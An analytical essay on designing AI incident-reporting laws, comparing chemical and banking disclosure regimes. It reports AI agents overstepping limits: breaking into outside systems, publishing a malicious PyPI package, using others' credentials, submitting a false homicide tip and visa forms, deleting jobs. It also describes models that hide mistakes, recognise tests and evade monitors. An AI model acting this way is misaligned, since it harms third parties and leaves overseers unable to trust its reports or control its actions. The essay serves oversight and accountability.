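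More than 120 companies joined, and they submitted over 10,000 studies and reports on risks that the law had required them to report immediately.

The figure of 10,000 documents somewhat overstates the concealment. A company reviewing decades of files had good reason to include anything doubtful, since leaving out a reportable study could cost more than $6,000. The cap also made extra documents free once the total reached $1 million, which took 167 studies at the lower rate. Some of the documents may never have been reportable, and some companies may honestly have read "substantial risk" more narrowly than the EPA did. Still, caution alone is unlikely to explain so many documents.

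Companies did not disclose everything under the amnesty. DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It later found the chemical in local drinking water at levels above its own guideline. The EPA received the evidence about the pregnancy only in 2001, from a lawyer for people who lived near the plant.

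In December 2005 DuPont settled the EPA's claims without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The $16.5 million total was well under a tenth of one percent of the company's sales that year.

Lawsuits over the harm cost DuPont much more. A class action paid for a panel of scientists, who found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. Private litigation had first exposed the evidence, because lawyers could demand DuPont's internal documents. This supports the case for liability, although the litigation took far too long for the people drinking the water.

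The EPA could not always act on what it learned. By 2005 it had used the 1976 law's main power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, partly because courts held it to a heavy burden of proof. In 2006 it relied on a voluntary agreement to phase out PFOA. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a reporting system for AI can show where officials already have authority to act and where they need more.

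Legislators who broaden the range of AI incidents that must be reported could borrow the EPA's amnesty. Developers would have perhaps six months to report past incidents for a low fixed penalty per incident, which would give officials a baseline for later reports. The EPA's offer worked because companies believed that the agency might otherwise find the studies. California would likewise need to convince developers that it might find unreported incidents, and any cap on total penalties would have to be high enough to deter a large developer from flooding officials with old logs.

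### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days, when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The law protects a bank from lawsuits by the customer it reports and forbids it to tell the customer about the report.

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* why this duty can produce too many reports. Officials can learn afterwards that a bank failed to report a criminal transaction, but they cannot easily tell whether its decision was reasonable at the time. A cautious bank therefore reports transactions it does not find very suspicious, a practice known as defensive filing.

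A simplified version of the argument needs only one condition. The bank files a report when:

q × d × F > c

Here q is the chance that the transaction is criminal, d is the chance that officials discover a crime the bank did not report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Suppose a report costs $200 and officials discover 5% of unreported crimes. With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 4% chance of being criminal. A fine of $1 million lowers that threshold to 0.4%.

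Suppose the bank has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being criminal, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 20,000 with a 0.5% chance. Officials can investigate 500 reports but cannot tell which are most likely to involve crime.

| | Fine of $100,000 | Fine of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,100 | 21,100 |
| Crimes among them | 100 | 200 |
| Crimes found in 500 investigations | About 45 | About 5 |

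The larger fine doubles the number of crimes in the files but cuts the number that officials find by about 90%. Takáts adds that a bank that reports everything has little reason to work out which customers are suspicious. He suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,800 would raise the cost of filing to $2,000 and bring the threshold back to 4%, even with the larger fine.

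The number of suspicious activity reports rose, as Takáts's model predicts, from about 62,000 in 1996 to 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Part of the growth came from more online fraud and from extending the reporting duty to casinos, money transmitters and other businesses. Takáts found that institutions filed more reports as fines increased, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That fits his model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the September 2001 attacks.

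Evidence is mixed on whether banks' reports are useful to law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020. It estimated that 72% had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws, including reports of large cash payments, in their investigations.

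An investigator who already has a suspect can search millions of reports for a name or an account number, so the volume does little harm, even though most of the reports will never come up. Volume does much more harm when officials hope new reports will alert them to crimes they don't know about. An AI agency would want to use reports in both ways, but incidents have no identifier like an account number. Searching old reports for a particular way of escaping a test environment would work only if developers described it in similar terms.

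Large fines do not guarantee that a bank will look for crime. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges over its failures to control money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its automated system had not monitored 92% of its transactions by volume over more than six years. A bank can report whatever its software flags to protect itself from penalties and still leave most of its transactions unmonitored.

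How far defensive filing would spread to AI depends on whom the report is about. A bank usually reports its customers, so a pointless report does the bank little harm beyond the extra paperwork. An AI developer that reports an escaped agent is reporting itself, as Cruise and DuPont had to, and those companies said too little. A duty to report users who try to build weapons would be much more like the banks' duty, and could easily produce the same flood of pointless reports. A law covering both kinds of event might produce too many reports about users and too few about the developer's own mistakes.

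### When the duty informed the regulator

NHTSA had proof within a day that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, while the EPA waited 20 years for DuPont's finding about the pregnant worker. Neither company reported the crucial fact as required, and both faced modest fines. But the Cruise crash happened on a public street, the police and the press knew that someone had been injured, and Cruise could hardly refuse to hand over the video. DuPont's finding was in its own medical records. An AI agent that breaks into another company leaves evidence for outsiders, as the Cruise crash did. An agent that disables a monitor on its developer's servers is closer to the DuPont case because the evidence is in the developer's own records. A reporting duty for such events will depend on inspectors, employees or courts that can get access to those records.

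Outside evidence also helps officials check reports that look normal. Researchers had to compare the German banks' estimates with actual defaults to see that the banks were too optimistic, because no single estimate would have revealed it. In the Gujarat experiment, someone likewise had to go back and remeasure the smoke.

Whether a company could lose something it needed seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine. Cruise's $2.1 million in fines would have been minor for General Motors, but the loss of a permit stopped the business. SB 53 doesn't create a permit that regulators could suspend, and its maximum fine per violation is less than NHTSA alone obtained from Cruise over its reports on a single crash. Raising the fine would help up to a point, although the banks' experience suggests reserving the heaviest penalties for clear omissions and not penalizing doubtful classifications.

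Officials must also be able to read the reports they receive. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that compulsory AI reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and expand as agencies gain capacity, because broad criteria can overwhelm them. Suspicious activity reports are an example. But if regulators applied this advice too strictly, they would create another trigger that misses events like the July breach. A frontier AI agency would have an easier job at first than the FDA, which receives more than two million device reports a year from thousands of companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so two or three competent analysts could get to know each one's reports well enough to notice when something was missing.

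All of this evidence comes from a skewed sample. Cruise and DuPont are well known because they were caught, and a duty that quietly led companies to fix their products would have produced no prosecution and probably no academic paper. Undiscovered concealment is also missing from the record, so the sample could make reporting duties look either less or more effective than they are. The study of device reports is less affected by this bias because it covered millions of filings and did not begin with a scandal. It found that companies filed at least 71% of their reports on time, based on when they said they had learned of the problem.

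## Whether developers know what they are asked to report

Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company learns of a problem, so a developer that has not noticed an incident does not have to report it. If a developer has misjudged its model, it will pass the mistake on to officials in good faith.

### Records and estimates

A developer can look up how much computing power a training run used, which tests it ran, and how heavily customers and staff use a model. But officials mostly care about what a model could do, how likely it is to misbehave, and how well its safeguards work, and the developer can only estimate those.

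| What officials might ask about | How the developer knows | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Records of chips and running time | Miscounting, or leaving out a later training run |
| Tests run and their scores | Test logs | Failed or abandoned runs missing from the list |
| Use by customers and staff | Account and server logs | Automated use that looks like one person |
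| Capabilities | Inference from test scores | Someone else gets more out of the model |
| Likelihood of misconduct | Inference from staged situations and past logs | The model behaves differently in tests, or nobody saw the misconduct |
| Effect of safeguards | Attacks by testers, replays of past incidents | A new kind of attack, or too few incidents to replay |

Replays of past incidents show how little evidence there can be on how well safeguards work. In its September 2026 assessment of break-ins by its own models, Anthropic tested whether the safeguards on its coding product would have stopped three of the break-ins, and found that they would have blocked two. The result is useful, but three cases are too few to give a reliable success rate.

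Developers know least about why a model did something. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed those three incidents, in which Claude models taking hacking tests gained access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, and by 9 September had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

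The correction took 41 days. A statement of cause filed within 15 days of the first disclosure would have contained the explanation that Anthropic later abandoned. The state laws allow a developer to amend a report but do not require it.

*Deviant Machines* separately rates its confidence that an AI agent was responsible for an incident and its confidence in the cause. Of the 16 entries in its table of incidents, 13 are rated high for responsibility. Only one is rated high for cause, an economic experiment in which academics could control the conditions. Officials can expect developers to report what happened fairly reliably, but why it happened much less so.

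### Why a capability test sets a floor

If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server. If it fails, testers have learned only that it failed under the conditions they set. In symbols:

s(e) ≤ max s(e′), taken over every possible set-up e′

Here e is the set-up the testers used, which includes the wording of the task, the software tools available, the time allowed and the computing power spent. The model's success rate in that set-up is s(e), and the right-hand side is the best that anyone could get out of the same model. Testers try a few set-ups, while users will try millions, and a better prompt or tool can raise the success rate without any change to the model. A test score is therefore a lower bound. (It can be too high if the model has cheated, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they broke into Hugging Face.)

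What developers learn about a model depends heavily on how long they let it run. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get an account on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published a malicious package that 15 systems installed. If testers had ended the run early, they might have recorded that the model could not register an account.

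Even within one set-up, repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do a task. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate p could still be as high as almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, from solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. At that rate, it could succeed almost 300 times if customers set it the same task 10,000 times. This calculation covers only customers who use the testers' prompt and tools.

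Later testing can change an estimate drastically. Anthropic's audits before release did not show that Mythos 5 would misbehave as severely as it did in the PyPI incident. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope and that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It built one after the incident, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in about 30%.

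The 80% measures willingness as well as skill, and applies to an unusual situation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Still, a report written when Mythos 5 came out could have omitted the behaviour that mattered most, even if it was honest.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models work out that they are being tested. Before releasing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025, Anthropic ran three families of scenarios meant to draw it into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model's writing showed many clear signs that it recognised the test. In a passage of its *System Card* (2025) reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had decided not to report the full results. It expected that the model also recognised tests without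 saying so in writing, and it did not trust the scenarios to be representative of behaviour in real situations.

It was more honest for Anthropic to withhold the flattering score than to publish it. But Anthropic could tell officials only that it did not know how Haiku 4.5 would behave when given an incentive to misbehave.

A simple model shows how far recognition can distort a result:

Measured rate of misconduct = w × a + (1 − w) × b

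Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. *Deviant Machines* describes a staged scenario in which Google's Gemini raised the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs. If the model recognised tests at that rate, 60%, testers would measure misconduct in 4% of runs. If a later model behaved the same way but recognised 95% of tests, they would measure 0.5%. Its developer could sincerely report an eightfold reduction in misconduct, even though the model was just as likely to misbehave when it took a situation to be real.

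If testers knew w, the share of runs in which the model recognizes that it is being tested, they could correct for it by dividing 4% by the remaining 40% of runs, which gives 10%. They usually know only how often the model writes about being in a test, which gives them a minimum for w.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. They might have stopped on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had written much the same thing there and carried on. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and says that building tests that show how a model typically behaves in use is an open research problem.

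Developers also use monitors to watch what models do outside tests. But models can sometimes evade or mislead those monitors, so a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

Developers should find it easier to know about incidents than about capabilities, because incidents have already happened and usually leave a record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is the best evidence so far of how long such a record can go unread.

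The post describes Claude models using basic software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing access tokens or fees to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described the real-world impact as minimal, but only for the cases it had identified "to date".

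The model submitted one of the 20 visa applications in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the State Department had processed none of them when they came to light. By August, Anthropic had already published its first report on models reaching the real internet and was reading old transcripts to find more cases, but reading old transcripts cannot stop a test that is still running.

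The false police tip shows the delay more precisely. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a police page about an unsolved killing at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. The police system marked the message as spam.

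Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and shut down the test the same day. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the review of old transcripts began in July with hacking tests and reached supposedly lower-risk tests last. That order was sensible, but it meant that any problems in the lower-risk tests would be found last. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although a note on Anthropic's own post gives the date as 8 October.

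A deadline counted from discovery would have covered only the last nine or ten days of the delay. Anthropic could have met a 15-day limit even though the police went almost 12 weeks without knowing about a false statement in a murder case.

Other incidents from 2026 took anything from days to months to surface.

| What happened | How the developer found out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research agents declined part of a safety experiment after reading another agent's refusal in a shared notebook | Staff noticed, although the usual measurements looked normal | 3 days |
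| An OpenAI model in training wrote instructions to itself to conceal mistakes | A monitor that read 20% of samples | 6 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip | Review of old transcripts | 72 days |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR | 7 months |

The last of these is the fourth of Anthropic's hacking incidents. Its July scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent that searched for transcripts to include had missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic was therefore wrong about which tests were connected to the internet, even though this seems like a simple matter of record.

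Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The police tip was already in Anthropic's logs when the company published this result. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe, so it does not contradict the result, but it shows how much a scan's findings depend on what the scan is designed to detect.

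Scans and monitors also cover only part of what models do. *Deviant Machines* reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models. In one internal case, an employee's agent started other agents whose old instructions bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs, probably unintentionally. At OpenAI, monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. As with the random rechecks in Gujarat, a monitor that reads a random 20% will probably catch a behaviour that occurs ten times (the chance is about 89%), but it will miss a one-off event four times out of five. Partial monitoring is therefore poor at finding single bad events, which are the main concern of a law on catastrophes.

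### The dark figure

Criminologists call crimes that never enter the official record the "dark figure." Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss explored the problem in 1967, and *Deviant Machines* argues that it is also inherent in the record of AI incidents. OpenAI has warned against using its own reports to judge how often models misbehave.

The number of recorded incidents is the number that occurred multiplied by the share detected and recorded. Suppose a developer's agents break the rules 1,000 times in a year, and the developer detects and reports 20% of the cases, or 200. The next year the agents break the rules only 600 times, but better monitoring catches half the cases, so the developer reports 300. The reported count has risen by 50% even though the true number has fallen by 40%. A legislator who saw only the reported counts would probably conclude that the agents had become less reliable,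 and might punish the developer for improving its monitoring.

One remedy is to run last year's monitor on this year's logs. In the example, it would detect about 120 cases, down from 200 the year before, making the improvement clear. This works only if the developer keeps both the old monitor and the logs, and if the agents have not changed in ways the old monitor can't detect.

Criminologists also use victim surveys, which ask a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The closest equivalent for AI is evidence that developers do not control. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and found AI agents probing data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. *Deviant Machines* notes that this finding moved the earliest known activity of this kind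 from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI has said that reviewing its own logs will take months.

If two searches are independent, their overlap gives an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists count fish this way:

Estimated total = A × B ÷ M

A and B are the numbers of events each search found, and M is the number found by both. Suppose a developer's monitors find 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 120. The two lists contain 60 different incidents, so another 60 are probably unknown.

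For Anthropic's two scans, the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, which would mean that none remain hidden. But both scans looked for signs of internet access, and Anthropic designed the second after it knew about all four incidents. Searches that miss the same incidents overlap more than independent searches would, which makes the estimated total too low. The overlap between Anthropic's list and an outsider's would be much better evidence.

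### What a duty could ask for

A law can require developers to describe how they tested a model, even though it cannot make them report what they do not know. For tests of capability, they would report the tools, time and number of attempts allowed, and give a range instead of a single score. It might be most informative to report whether the model was still improving when the testers stopped. If its success rate had levelled off after 20 hours, the result is probably close to the best that set-up can achieve, but if the rate was still rising, officials should expect somebody to do better. For tests of conduct, developers could report how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

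The most useful addition to incident reports would be the number of cases examined, which is like the mileage missing from car-crash reports. The UK AI Security Institute provided this number in August, after agents in its hacking tests took actions that nobody had authorized. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the real maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. *Deviant Machines* identifies the institute's report as the only source in its collection that gives the number of runs.

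| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| All others | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine in 43 for its model. The shares are still imprecise. If the runs were independent, nine in 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, so the rates do not apply to the products customers use. In this case, the government's testers saw the behaviour first and the developer investigated afterwards, which reverses the usual order.

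Developers could also report what share of their agents' work they monitor, broken down into training, testing, internal use and customer use. A company that monitored less to avoid finding incidents, as sceptics fear, would have to report the drop. High coverage can still mislead, because a monitor may scan everything and fail to detect many incidents. Officials could test this by having someone plant fake incidents in the logs. If the monitor caught 45 out of 50, its detection rate for incidents of that kind would be 90%, though real ones may be harder to detect.

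Each incident report should give the dates when the event happened, when it was discovered, and when the developer told those affected. Average delays calculated from these dates can mislead because they leave out events that nobody has found yet. A report on July filed at the end of that month, for example, would have omitted the police tip. Recent months will always look better than they turn out to be, so officials should review each month again a year later before comparing it with another.

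None of this looks very expensive for a developer that already keeps the logs. Anthropic published the size of its scans though no law required it to. The planted incidents would cost more, mainly because they take staff time, and the agency would need people who could make them convincing.

### Signs that developers are learning

A developer that understands its models better should be surprised by them less often. Before each release, it could predict how often its agents would break particular rules in internal use, then compare the prediction with what its monitors found over the next six months. An official could see whether the predictions were becoming more accurate without understanding the model. Passing a test built from the last incident is weaker evidence of understanding. Anthropic's pre-release tests now cover the situations behind its 2026 incidents, but the company acknowledges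 that they did not cover them beforehand and that other gaps probably remain.

Time to detection should fall too, while coverage holds steady or rises. According to Bot Mutiny, after the October disclosures Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When it restores access, the time it takes to detect the next incident will be a fair test of that monitoring.

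The most convincing evidence would come from outside the company. If METR or a government institute tested a model for longer and with better tools, and barely raised the developer's estimate, the original tests were probably good. If researchers like those at Transluce searched public records and found only events that developers had already logged, the number of events developers miss would be small. So far, outside searches have mostly found something new.
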